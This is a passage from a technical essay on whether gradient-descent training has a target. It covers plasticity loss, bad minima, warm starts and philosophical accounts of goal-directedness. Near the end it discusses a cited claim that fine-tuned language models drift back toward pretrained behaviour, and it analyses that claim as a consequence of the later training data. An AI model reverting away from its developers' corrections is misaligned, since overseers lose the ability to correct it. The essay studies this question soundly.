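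This result covers one network at one rewind point, which Frankle and colleagues suggest may lie just at the transition between unstable and stable training. Nobody changed the weights of either copy, so it also isn't a recovery from a perturbation. The two copies ended in the same basin, but this doesn't show that either returned to a place it had been before.

*Learning-rate rewinding*, a variant of pruning, comes closer to the everyday idea of healing. It removes the smallest weights from a trained network, then continues training with the surviving weights at their final values and the learning rate back at the start of its schedule. Paul and colleagues report that this works as well as returning the weights to an early checkpoint. If training instead continues at a learning rate a hundred times below its peak, and without weight decay, the networks can't be pruned as far before they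 lose accuracy.

In this case training does start from the damaged network, and its accuracy recovers if the steps are large enough. But Paul and colleagues compare the variants by test error and weight sizes, and neither shows whether the repaired network is in its old basin. A high learning rate helps a network recover its accuracy but might also move it into a different basin. Measuring the barrier to the undamaged network after every epoch of such a repair would show whether this happens.

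## Damage that changes the solution or stops the loss from recovering

Noise and pruning change the weights directly, but earlier training can also leave a network with weights that later training doesn't repair. A network that moves to a new task keeps its weights, and gradient descent on the new loss starts from them. We can therefore treat past training as a perturbation that moved the network away from the random weights where training normally begins. The natural comparison is a *fresh* network, which learns the same data from new random weights.

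In the worst cases, the loss stays higher than a fresh network's. In milder ones, the network fits its training data perfectly but does worse on new examples, or does equally well on ordinary examples but computes its answers differently.

### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity* means that a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things. It differs from forgetting because a network can keep its old skills and still fail to learn new ones.

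*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that trained image classifiers on long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, each task was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear model, and some were worse. The networks hadn't trained on the test pictures, so this result alone doesn't show whether they failed to fit their training pictures or fitted them and failed to generalize.

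Other experiments measured the fit itself. Dohare and colleagues trained a tiny network to imitate a larger one while some of the inputs slowly changed. The loss, measured as squared error, was low at first and then rose for every step size and type of neuron they tried. With two common types of neuron, it rose to the level of a linear model. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) reports that accuracy on the training data fell over successive tasks, both when the tasks shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits and when they gave the pictures new random labels.

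People who call loss recovery trivial assume that gradient descent will reach a low loss from almost any starting point. The weights produced by long training are an exception, though nobody designed them to be one. So when the loss recovers after a perturbation, that result was not guaranteed.

### Dead units, growing weights and falling rank

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks that had lost plasticity, including a growing number of dead units. Many networks use ReLU units, which are hidden neurons that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every example. It then contributes nothing, and the slopes for its incoming weights are zero.

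For example, suppose a network with one such neuron computes v·max(0, ux) and has to output 1 for the input 1. Its loss is zero at u = v = 1. If a perturbation pushes u below zero, the output becomes 0 and the loss rises to ½. Small changes to u and any change to v then leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't reduce the loss.

Random noise can cause this failure because it happens at every negative value of u, whereas in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² it required an exact balance between the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would push u from 1 to below zero about 16 per cent of the time. Weight decay doesn't revive the neuron, because it shrinks u towards zero without making it positive.

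In a larger network, other neurons can compensate for a dead one, until too many have died. After 800 tasks with shuffled digits, up to 25 per cent of the units in Dohare and colleagues' networks were dead. With Adam, the share reached about 60 per cent early in training.

The weights also grew steadily. Large weights tend to make the loss surface curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows descent. The regression example with weight decay had this problem on a small scale.

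The third change was a fall in the *effective rank* of the hidden layers, which measures how many units would be enough to produce a layer's output. To calculate it, we take the singular values of the layer's outputs, which measure how strongly those outputs vary in each independent direction, and divide each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because the second direction adds little. A layer with a low effective rank has many units that duplicate one another, so the network has less variety to build on when it learns a new task.

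These changes accompany loss of plasticity, but it is less clear that they cause it. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested weight size, saturated units and measures of rank as explanations. Each correlated positively with plasticity in some constructed learning problems and negatively in others.

Even counting dead units can mislead. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell as a network learned more image categories, partly because the images used for the count also became more varied, so each unit was more likely to respond to at least one of them. The paper therefore compares the count with that of a network reset for each task.

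### States that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that gradient descent can't leave certain sets of weights. One such set consists of networks with frozen units, such as dead ReLU units. If a unit stays frozen on all the data the network is trained on, its incoming weights never change. Another set consists of networks with *cloned* units, which always have the same output and receive the same corrections, so they can never become different.

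Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that computes only weighted sums. It can reproduce its inputs exactly, with zero loss, if each hidden unit carries one input. Overwriting the second unit's incoming and outgoing weights with copies of the first unit's makes the network output twice the first input and zero for the second. If the training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the loss jumps to 1. Training then corrects the first output and lowers the loss to ½, but no further, because the two units stay identical and can carry only one number between them.

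The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, and the result for clones extends to momentum and Adam if the optimizer starts when the cloning does. But noise can break the symmetry. In Joudaki and colleagues' experiments with fully connected networks, a single step with gradient noise at 1 per cent of the gradient's length was enough to start an escape. Vision transformers also escaped after a small perturbation but did not move far. Small noise often isn't enough to revive a dead unit. With u at −1, the noise would have to exceed 1.

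Under Flint's definition, these results describe the edges of a basin of attraction and show how to widen it. Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which adds occasional resets of the least-used units to ordinary training. Each reset gives a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that it hardly disturbs what the network has learned. In one experiment, this method reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

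That experiment used CIFAR-100, starting with five categories of picture and adding five more at a time. Once all 100 were available, a standard network was 5 per cent less accurate than a fresh one, while continual backpropagation prevented this drop in accuracy entirely. By Flint's standard, training with these repairs is a stronger optimizing system than plain training.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. *L2 regularization*, which works much like weight decay, kept the networks improving for at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. With shuffled digits, it only reduced the loss of plasticity, and the share of dead units kept rising. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, helped Joudaki and colleagues' cloned networks escape but made the loss of plasticity worse in Dohare and colleagues' digit experiments. So keeping units from becoming identical is evidently not enough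 to keep a network able to learn.

### Gradual change and language models

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspect that abrupt switches between tasks cause much of the damage. When they changed one task into the next in small steps, for example by blending the old and new versions of each picture, the networks stayed able to learn for longer.

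Their explanation is that the loss landscape then changes only slightly at each step, so the weights stay in the basin around the old minimum as it moves. They prove this assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum and that each small change of task amounts to a slight linear transformation of the weights.

The second assumption guarantees that the new loss has a minimum exactly as low as the old one, so the proof assumes that a good solution exists. The first assumption rules out flat directions, such as the line of equally good solutions in the regression example without weight decay. The proof therefore describes a system that never leaves its basin.

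Gradual change doesn't always protect a network, since Dohare and colleagues' imitation task also changed slowly. Unchanging data may not be safe either. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting their vocabulary tables. The models learned eight languages in turn, from 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss on unseen text fell.

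At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. But every model eventually learned it more slowly, the two smallest after the first cycle and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The point at which this slowdown began grew with the number of weights to the power of about 0.83, so a model ten times as large trains only about 6.7 times as long before slowing. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate that a model with a billion weights would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, though they tested nothing above 314 million weights.

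They also trained the three smallest models on an unchanging mixture of the eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn.

The internal changes again did not reliably indicate how much plasticity a model had lost. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, but the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity without any rise in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

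This is evidence that the models learn more slowly, but not that their loss gets stuck. The effects are also small, a few per cent or less for the larger models. If one of these models were perturbed, its loss would probably still recover, but how long that takes may depend on how much the model has already been trained.

### Perfect training accuracy and a worse network

Training can also recover a perfect fit and still arrive at a bad solution. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels until they had memorized them, then restored the correct labels and continued training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared these networks with ones trained from random weights.

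| Training method | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random crops and flips of the pictures | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With L2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99 per cent in every row, and starting from the bad weights didn't slow down the fit. By training accuracy alone, the networks would appear to have recovered completely, although one of them misclassified 44 per cent of new pictures.

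Plain stochastic gradient descent made only small repairs to the bad weights. The network moved a distance equal to about 21 per cent of the length of its final weight vector, compared with 95 per cent for one that started from random weights. Training also left part of the perturbation uncorrected in the regression example without weight decay.

This result weakens the claim that recovery reveals a specific target. Plain training fits the training data equally well from two starting points, but the solution it finds generalizes well from only one of them. If the target consists of the properties that training restores after a perturbation, it includes fitting the training data but not generalizing well.

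### Did regularization restore the same solution?

With all three additions, the two networks have the same test accuracy, but this does not establish whether training found the same solution again. Liu and colleagues measured neither the distance nor the loss barrier between the two final networks. Both networks ended almost equally far from the original random weights, at 3.92 and 3.90 on the paper's scale, but they could still be far from each other.

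Networks with equal accuracy can still differ considerably. Each network misclassifies about 4.7 per cent of the test pictures, so the two could disagree on more than 9 per cent if their mistakes never coincided. Kwok and colleagues' perturbed copies of ResNet-20 also matched in accuracy despite high barriers between them. The results are therefore evidence that regularization leads to a good solution from either start, but they don't show that it leads to the same one.

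Liu and colleagues also report that the regularized network moved much farther from its bad starting point, a distance 12.4 times the length of its final weight vector. This ratio is hard to interpret because L2 regularization shrinks the weights, and a shorter final vector makes the ratio larger. Just shrinking every weight to about a thirteenth of its starting size would give the same ratio.

Two of the three additions change what training minimizes. L2 regularization adds a penalty to the loss, and cropping and flipping the images adds new training examples, so a solution that was perfect for the plain loss may not be perfect for the new one. Momentum changes only the update rule, but it almost closed the gap by itself. With a coefficient of 0.9, momentum can make steps up to ten times as long when the slope stays the same, so longer steps may account for much of its effect. Liu and colleagues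 note that unusually large learning rates might let plain training recover from a bad start.

### Warm starts

A disturbance can do harm even without random labels. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset and then on all of it, as a company might when new data arrive. The labels were correct throughout. They compared these *warm-started* networks with networks trained from scratch on all the data.

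On CIFAR-10, a warm-started ResNet-18 trained with Adam classified 74.4 per cent of unseen pictures correctly, against 78.0 per cent for a fresh one, although both fitted the training data. Just a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower accuracy on unseen pictures. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, was hardly affected, as we would expect when there aren't several separate minima for training to end in.

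L2 penalties and two other kinds of regularization helped but did not close the gap, whereas regularization did close it in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Ash and Adams trained differently here, with a low, constant learning rate and no altered images.

Some combinations of learning rate and batch size let warm-started networks match fresh ones, but training then took about as long as starting over. The final weights of these warm-started networks had little correlation with their starting weights. They recovered by abandoning the earlier solution, so a test that required them to return to it would have counted the best outcome as a failure.

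Ash and Adams's remedy is itself a perturbation. Before each new round of training, they shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little random noise. In a simple ReLU network, shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change which answers the network chooses, but makes it less confident. The next round starts from weights that fit the data slightly worse but train better.

### Early and late deficits

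In some animals, covering one eye early in life permanently harms its vision. Neural networks also have such *critical learning periods*. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for them in networks that only multiply and add, so dead units can't be the cause. Their model adds the outputs of two pathways, and the experiment stops one pathway from learning for a while.

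A version with four weights shows why timing matters. Let the output for the input 1 be a₁a₂ + b₁b₂, let the correct output be 1, and start all four weights at 0.01. In normal training, both products grow to ½. If the b weights are frozen until the error reaches zero, a₁a₂ grows to 0.9999 instead. The gradient is then zero, so b₁b₂ stays at 0.0001 even after the b weights are unfrozen. Freezing them after both products have reached ½ changes nothing, because the gradient is already zero.

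Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern in pathways with four layers of weights. When they froze one pathway for 150 epochs at the beginning of training, the other pathway learned everything. A freeze in the middle of training affected only what the network had not yet learned, and a late freeze had almost no effect. In every case, the whole network ended up computing the same function.

In their other experiment, they trained a network to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table built from five underlying patterns, training on 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. They had first trained the network on a different table built from ten patterns. If that first phase was short, the network later filled in the missing entries well. If it lasted until the network had learned many of the ten patterns, the network still fit the visible entries but did worse on the hidden ones.

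The harm here came from long exposure, so the pathway experiment doesn't show that only early damage lasts. The harm also disappeared when the network could see 3,000 or 4,000 entries. With 4,000, the network ended with exactly five patterns whatever it had learned before. So with enough data it came close to same-function recovery, but with less it recovered only its fit to the visible entries.

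### Equal loss, different behaviour

The two-pathway network gives the same output for every input, with or without an early freeze, as long as both pathways work. If the first pathway is later silenced, the network that learned undisturbed still outputs ½, while the one that had an early freeze outputs almost nothing. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would have shown same-function recovery and missed this difference.

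Liu and colleagues also tested the networks on test pictures altered very slightly in the way most likely to cause a mistake. Networks that had started from random labels and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were easier to mislead than networks that had started from random weights, although both classified every training picture correctly. In a small two-dimensional example, the network that started from random labels had a tangled boundary between two well-separated groups of points. The boundary passed close to many of the points, so tiny changes could move a point across it.

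Loss barriers give some information about such differences. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of a dataset, each with the same number of images per category. With mini-batches of 32 images, barriers formed between the copies except in networks with a single hidden layer. Larger mini-batches or smaller learning rates partly prevented the barriers.

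Hepburn and colleagues then found that networks in the same basin gave the same wrong answer more often than networks in different basins. Returning to the same basin is therefore better evidence than recovering the loss that a network will behave as it did before, though sharing mistakes is only a tendency. Hepburn and colleagues also trained the copies on different data rather than perturbing their weights. To test whether the tendency holds after a perturbation, an experimenter would have to perturb one copy, train both on the same data, and count the mistakes they share.

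## Whether the target belongs to training or to the loss it is given

When training repaired a damaged network, it usually restored the fit to the training data and often little else. An engineer decides what counts as a good fit by writing the loss and choosing the data. Training may therefore have a target of its own, or it may just descend any loss it is given, as a marble rolls to the bottom of any bowl. Philosophers and engineers were arguing about what separates a marble from a goal-directed system long before large neural networks existed, and we can apply their tests to gradient descent.

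### Feedback and energy

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify the behaviour of animals and machines without looking at how they are built. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because although somebody designed it for a purpose, its hands don't move towards any final state.

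The 1943 paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under *negative feedback*, where the difference between the current state and the goal determines the correction. Gradient descent can fit this description exactly. In the regression example, the slope for both weights is the model's prediction minus the correct answer, so each correction is proportional to the remaining error. The paper also describes how feedback fails. If a machine that follows a moving light turns much too far, it gets a stronger signal in the opposite direction, turns too far again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. The square-root program does the same thing when someone sets its estimate to 25.

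A marble in a round bowl is also pulled back by a force that grows with its distance from the bottom. Rosenblueth and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their first division would exclude it. They call behaviour *active* if the object is the source of the energy, and *passive* if the energy comes from the immediate input. Someone who pushes a marble up the side of a bowl gives it the energy to roll back, but someone who overwrites a weight doesn't supply the electricity that the computer uses to correct it.

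Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, makes a similar distinction by interpreting a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. He argues that this explains the usual signs of goal-directedness, including persistence and negative feedback. A marble at rest in a bowl is in equilibrium, so the bottom of the bowl is an attractor but not a goal. A computer during a training run is far from equilibrium, since it draws power, gives off heat and stops if unplugged.

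Both accounts distinguish computers from marbles, but not gradient descent from much simpler programs. The program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero and a simulation of a marble with friction also run on electricity. Gradient descent with momentum is very nearly such a simulation.

Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that teleological systems can be deterministic, and Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that their account of teleology is consistent with physical determinism. On either account, then, proving from the descent inequality that the loss must fall is not enough to show that training has no goal.

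### Nagel's independence condition

Philosophers developed the ideas of 1943 into what Ernest Nagel called the *system-property* view of goals. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) lists Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite among the view's main figures in the early 1950s. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Sommerhoff wanted a single account that covered people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems. The view relies on plasticity and persistence, the two properties that Lee and McShea later measured. On this view, a system's goal depends only on its present organization, not on a designer's intentions.

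Nagel's example in "Teleology Revisited" (1977) is the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. But a marble is also plastic and persistent, and Nagel conceded that these two properties alone would make almost any return to equilibrium goal-directed. He therefore added a third requirement, from Sommerhoff, that the variables controlling the system be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one must be able to occur with any value of the others at the same moment. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, found all three requirements reasonable.

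The requirement is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which variables must be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers several readings and rejects each. His counterexamples mostly involve pendulums, but they have close equivalents in training.

On the simplest reading, any two independent variables are enough. An ideal marble fails, but a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band passes, because the local temperature changes the length of the band. Bedau thinks an unpredictable length obviously doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Training also passes, because the random choice of mini-batch is independent of the current weights. But it would be odd if training had a goal when it used mini-batches and not when it used all the data at every step.

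Another reading requires two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles. A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it meets this requirement, because both gravity and the magnet pull it back. Training with weight decay arguably does too, because the gradient of the data loss pulls the weights towards a good fit and the penalty pulls them towards zero. But in both cases, adding the second force seems too small a change to give a goal to a process that had none.

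The most important reading for gradient descent requires the correction to be independent of the disturbance. On the bowl L(θ) = ½θ² with a step size of 0.1, pushing the weight to 2 makes the next correction −0.2. The displacement completely determines this correction, so gradient descent fails the test, as the marble does. A network with a billion weights also fails, because its weights and data still determine a single gradient, even though that gradient is far harder to calculate.

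The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that this reading also excludes most genuine cases, because a system that corrects errors well must match its corrections to the errors. Nagel replied that we should ignore any connection that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature link the two only because of how the machine is built.

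With this change, training passes. A computer stores a weight and its correction as two numbers in separate parts of its memory, and no physical law makes the second −0.1 times the first. If we delete the line of code that links them, any combination can occur. So the correction depends on the displacement if we hold the program fixed, but is independent of it if we hold only the hardware fixed.

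Bedau argues against Nagel that the marble now passes too. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble's displacement no longer produces a matching force back to the bottom, so the link between displacement and force depended partly on the bowl's shape. He also rejects the proposal that the causal connection must be complicated. One could make the length of a pendulum depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the pendulum still wouldn't have a goal. For the same reason, we shouldn't conclude that training has a goal just because a large network's gradient takes billions of operations to compute.

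### Where to look for the goal

Bedau thinks marbles and pendulums lack value. A woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl needn't benefit anyone. If people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is level, its movement serves their goal, although the marble rolls exactly as before. He therefore argues that a system's dynamics can't determine whether it is goal-directed.

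If Bedau is right, no perturbation experiment can show that training has a goal. A run that trains a useful translation system and a run that fits meaningless numbers may recover equally well from the same perturbation. On his account, the translation run is part of a goal-directed system because people benefit from the result or expect to, and the goal comes from those people.

Okasha also thinks the system-property view has probably failed, but he looks for what is missing inside the system. He suggests that goal-directed processes may have an inner state that represents the goal, which the system can compare with its actual state. If these processes share no such feature, he concludes, people may be projecting goal-directedness onto nature.

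On this suggestion, training has a stronger claim to a target than a marble does. The square-root program stores the number 2 and compares it with the square of its estimate. A classifier's training program likewise stores the correct labels and compares them with the network's outputs. A bowl contains no separate record of where the marble should end up. But the training program represents only the desired outputs, not the weights that would produce them, so it cannot distinguish one set of weights that fits perfectly from another.

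This helps with a problem that critics raised against the system-property view. Tugby describes Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We can't tell from its behaviour whether its goal is a mouse or a bird. Similarly, if a run is stuck because all its hidden units are dead, its weights no longer move, so watching them won't reveal its target. But we can still read the loss and the data in the training program. Suppes, following Nagel, thought that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine the program that controls it. That may be true of protozoa, but we can examine the program that runs gradient descent.

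### Changing the target

In most training programs, we can find the target in a few lines of code and change it by editing them. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target set and leave it equally robust. A robot that moves a vase to one place is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers can make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball in a valley generally isn't retargetable. A tree is somewhere in between, according to *The ground of optimization*, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

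Changing one number is enough to change the target of the square-root program, but it has to be the number in the slope. Flint's code calculates (x² − 2)² on one line and its slope, 4x(x² − 2), on another, and only the slope determines the next estimate. If we change the subtracted 2 to a 3 in the first line, the stated objective changes but the program still returns √2. It returns √3 if we make the same change in the slope. Neural network software usually derives the slopes from the loss automatically, so there it is enough to edit the loss.

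Other edits to the slope or the update work less well. The last column does not account for a few exceptional values, such as zero in the first two rows.

| Edit | Where the estimate goes | Starting values that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | √2 or −√2 | Within about 22.4 of zero |
| Replace 2 with 3 | √3 or −√3 | Within about 22.4 of zero |
| Replace 2 with 300 | Jumps back and forth around a root | None |
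| Add the slope instead of subtracting it | 0 | Within about 1.4 of zero |

Replacing 2 with 3 clearly retargets the program, since the target changes and the program still recovers from almost exactly the same pushes. Replacing it with 300 fails because the curvature at the new root is 2,400, and with a step size of 0.001 the program can't settle where the curvature is above 2,000. Reversing the sign makes the local maximum at zero the target, but the program reaches it from a much narrower range. From anywhere beyond √2, the estimate grows until the program crashes. So a small edit can also produce a system that is much less robust or never settles.

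The failure at 300 shows that the target doesn't belong to the loss alone. The loss has a minimum at √300, but the step size keeps the program from settling there. When a loss has many minima, the starting weights and the update rule also affect which one a run reaches.

Real networks are retargetable in a similar way. Liu and colleagues' classifiers could both fit correct labels and memorize random ones, with the same architecture and update rule. But Flint's condition of equal robustness may fail over many changes of target, since Dohare and colleagues' networks became worse at learning as one task followed another.

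Unlike recovery, retargetability distinguishes training from a ball in a real valley, but not from every simple attractor. In a simulation of a marble in a bowl, a programmer can move the bowl's lowest point by editing one number, and the marble will roll there just as reliably. So the difference between training and the ball is partly that software is easier to change than a physical valley.

### Robust weights and a fragile loss

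Flint's idea of duality explains why a system can be both robust and fragile. In training, the loss and the data are part of what does the optimizing, and only the weights are optimized. In the regression example, training completely removes a push of (2, 2) to the weights. But if someone changes the stored answer from 2 to 3, training moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) and keeps them there, because the program cannot detect that the 3 is a mistake. If the 2 is later restored, training returns the weights to (1, 1), so the temporary error had the same effect as a push to the weights.

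The more reliably training corrects its weights, the more reliably it reaches the wrong target when the loss is mistaken. Bedau raises a similar problem for the system-property view. A faulty system can be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state, so the view implies that the wrong state is the system's goal.

Supporters of the view can accept this. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener considered a weapon that could be organized so that it kills innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. This seems the right answer for training. If an engineer mistypes a label, the run's target is to fit the mistyped label, and it helps to have separate words for the engineer's intention and the state the run evolves towards.

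Gradient descent is a procedure for moving towards low values of whatever loss it is given. It has no target until someone supplies that loss, just as gravity has no lowest point until there is some ground. Flint's definition applies to the whole system of computer, program, loss and data, and that system does have a target.

### When the loss itself changes

An engineer may also change the loss partway through training. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish an amoeba, which only follows the source it reacts to, from a cat, which runs towards the place where a mouse is about to be. Plain gradient descent is like the amoeba. If the minimum m of the loss ½(θ − m)² moves by 0.01 at every step and the step size is 0.1, the weight θ follows at a constant distance of 0.1. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the distance is only 0.01, because the stored velocity carries the weight in the direction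 the minimum has been moving, which is a simple kind of extrapolation.

Neither version tends to return to an earlier minimum, so it would be surprising if a network training on a new loss went back to what it learned under an old one. Ji and colleagues claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models do something like this. They say that a model fine-tuned to behave as its developers want tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour during further fine-tuning.

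Whether such a drift reveals a target other than the loss depends on what the later loss was. If the later examples directly reward the old behaviour, gradient descent on them explains the return. In the regression model, gradient descent on the later data can restore the old behaviour even when those data don't include it.

Suppose pretraining leaves the weights at (1, 1), so the model predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). Fine-tuning then trains it to predict 0 for that input, which moves the weights to (0, 1). A third phase trains only on the input (1, 1), and the result depends on that input's label.

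| Correct answer for (1, 1) in the third phase | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as the pretrained model would say | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| 1, as the fine-tuned model would say | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The model drifts back toward its pretrained behaviour only if the later data agree with what it learned in pretraining. In the first row, the prediction for (1, 0) goes halfway back to its pretrained value, although the third phase does not include that input. The input used in the third phase shares the first weight with (1, 0), so restoring the old answer for one partly restores it for the other. In the second row, nothing changes because the fine-tuned model already fits the example. In the third row, the model moves farther from its pretrained behaviour.

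A pretrained model may well have a lower loss on ordinary text than a fine-tuned one, since it has learned to predict such text. An experimenter could check this by comparing the two models' losses on the later data. If the pretrained model's loss is lower, we would expect descent on the later loss to move the fine-tuned model toward the pretrained one.

The speed of a return is harder to interpret. The two-weight network that outputs ab times its input can reach an output of 1 for the input 1 with weights of about (3, 0.33). If we fine-tune it to output 0, with a step size of 0.1, it ends near (2.97, 0). Its output is now zero, but the first weight is still large. When we train it to output 1 again, it reaches about 0.987 in two steps. A network that starts with both weights at 0.1, and so also outputs almost zero, needs 44 steps to get that far. Relearning is fast because the first phase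 of training left a large weight, which the outputs don't reveal.

However, this trace is not a target. The same network learns to output −1 equally fast, though no earlier phase rewarded that output. A useful control for a fast return in a language model would therefore be to train the fine-tuned model on a new behaviour about as hard to learn as the old one. If it learned both at the same speed, the earlier training would have made the model easier to change in general, without giving it any particular tendency to go back. If it learned the old behaviour much faster, its weights would still contain something specific to that behaviour. Descent on the later loss would still have restored the behaviour, but it would have needed to change the weights less.

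## How much evidence a recovery gives

A language model's quick return to its old behaviour is hard to interpret until we know how quickly it would have learned something else. Every recovery needs a comparison like this, and we can make it exact with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. We multiply the odds we gave the first explanation beforehand by this ratio to get its odds afterwards. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

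The probabilities in this table are invented. "Specific target" means training tends towards one particular solution, and "anywhere low" means it ends at whatever low-loss weights it happens to reach.

| Observation | First explanation | Second explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss recovers | Specific target: 0.99 | Anywhere low: 0.98 | 1.01 |
| The loss recovers | Specific target: 0.99 | A program that does not correct itself: 0.001 | 990 |
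| The run ends in the same basin | Specific target: 0.9 | Anywhere low: 0.1 | 9 |

If we start out thinking that the two kinds of descent are equally likely, seeing the loss recover should raise our probability for the specific target to about 50.3 per cent. Seeing a return to the same basin would raise it to 90 per cent.

Much of the dispute over the square-root program comes from the choice of comparison. Flint is right that its recovery is remarkable compared with a web server's behavior, and his critics are right that nearly all other programs that go downhill would recover too.

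With these numbers, a failure to recover would halve the odds of a specific target, because failure has a probability of 0.01 if there is a specific target and 0.02 under the other explanation. Failure is more informative than recovery, but it is rare under both explanations.

Repeating a test does not always add much evidence. Ten independent returns to the same basin would multiply the odds by 9 ten times, or by about 3.5 billion in total. But suppose the 0.1 stands for the one network in ten whose basin is so wide that the push can't move the network out of it. That network would stay in its basin after every push, so ten returns would be hardly stronger evidence than one.

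The 0.1 is also the least certain number in the table, because a small push late in training may never move a network out of its basin, whichever kind of descent is used. If the true value is 0.85, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.06.

### Whether most good solutions compute the same function

Same-function recovery could mean that training pulled the network back to a particular solution. The strongest rival explanation is that most low-loss weights compute nearly the same function, so any run that reaches a low loss will match any other. If so, same-function recovery is as uninformative as loss recovery.

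In the regression example, the answer depends on the data. With only one training example, weights that fit it equally well can give different outputs for the input (1, 0). If we add a second example with input (1, 0) and correct answer 1, only the weights (1, 1) fit both, so every successful run learns the same function, whatever happened to it before.

To find out whether neural networks are like this, we need low-loss weights that gradient descent did not find. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, found some with a procedure they call *guess and check*, which draws random weights until the network classifies every training picture correctly. If someone overwrites the weights, the procedure can start drawing again, so it recovers from any perturbation without going downhill. It also stops at whichever low-loss weights it draws first.

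Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, on two categories of picture. They had to keep the training sets tiny, between 2 and 32 pictures, because tossing a coin for each of 16 pictures labels them all correctly only once in 65,536 attempts on average. The networks found by guessing weights did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. This supports the *volume hypothesis*, which is that solutions that generalize well take up far more of the space of weights than solutions that don't.

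In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks of each kind, using 16 pictures of handwritten zeros and sevens. When they drew the starting weights evenly from −1 to 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, gradient descent classified 83.6 per cent of new pictures correctly and guessing 82.8 per cent. But weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies every training picture correctly, and training nearly stops. With properly scaled starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while guessing did no better than before. Making the network wider also helped gradient descent but not guessing.

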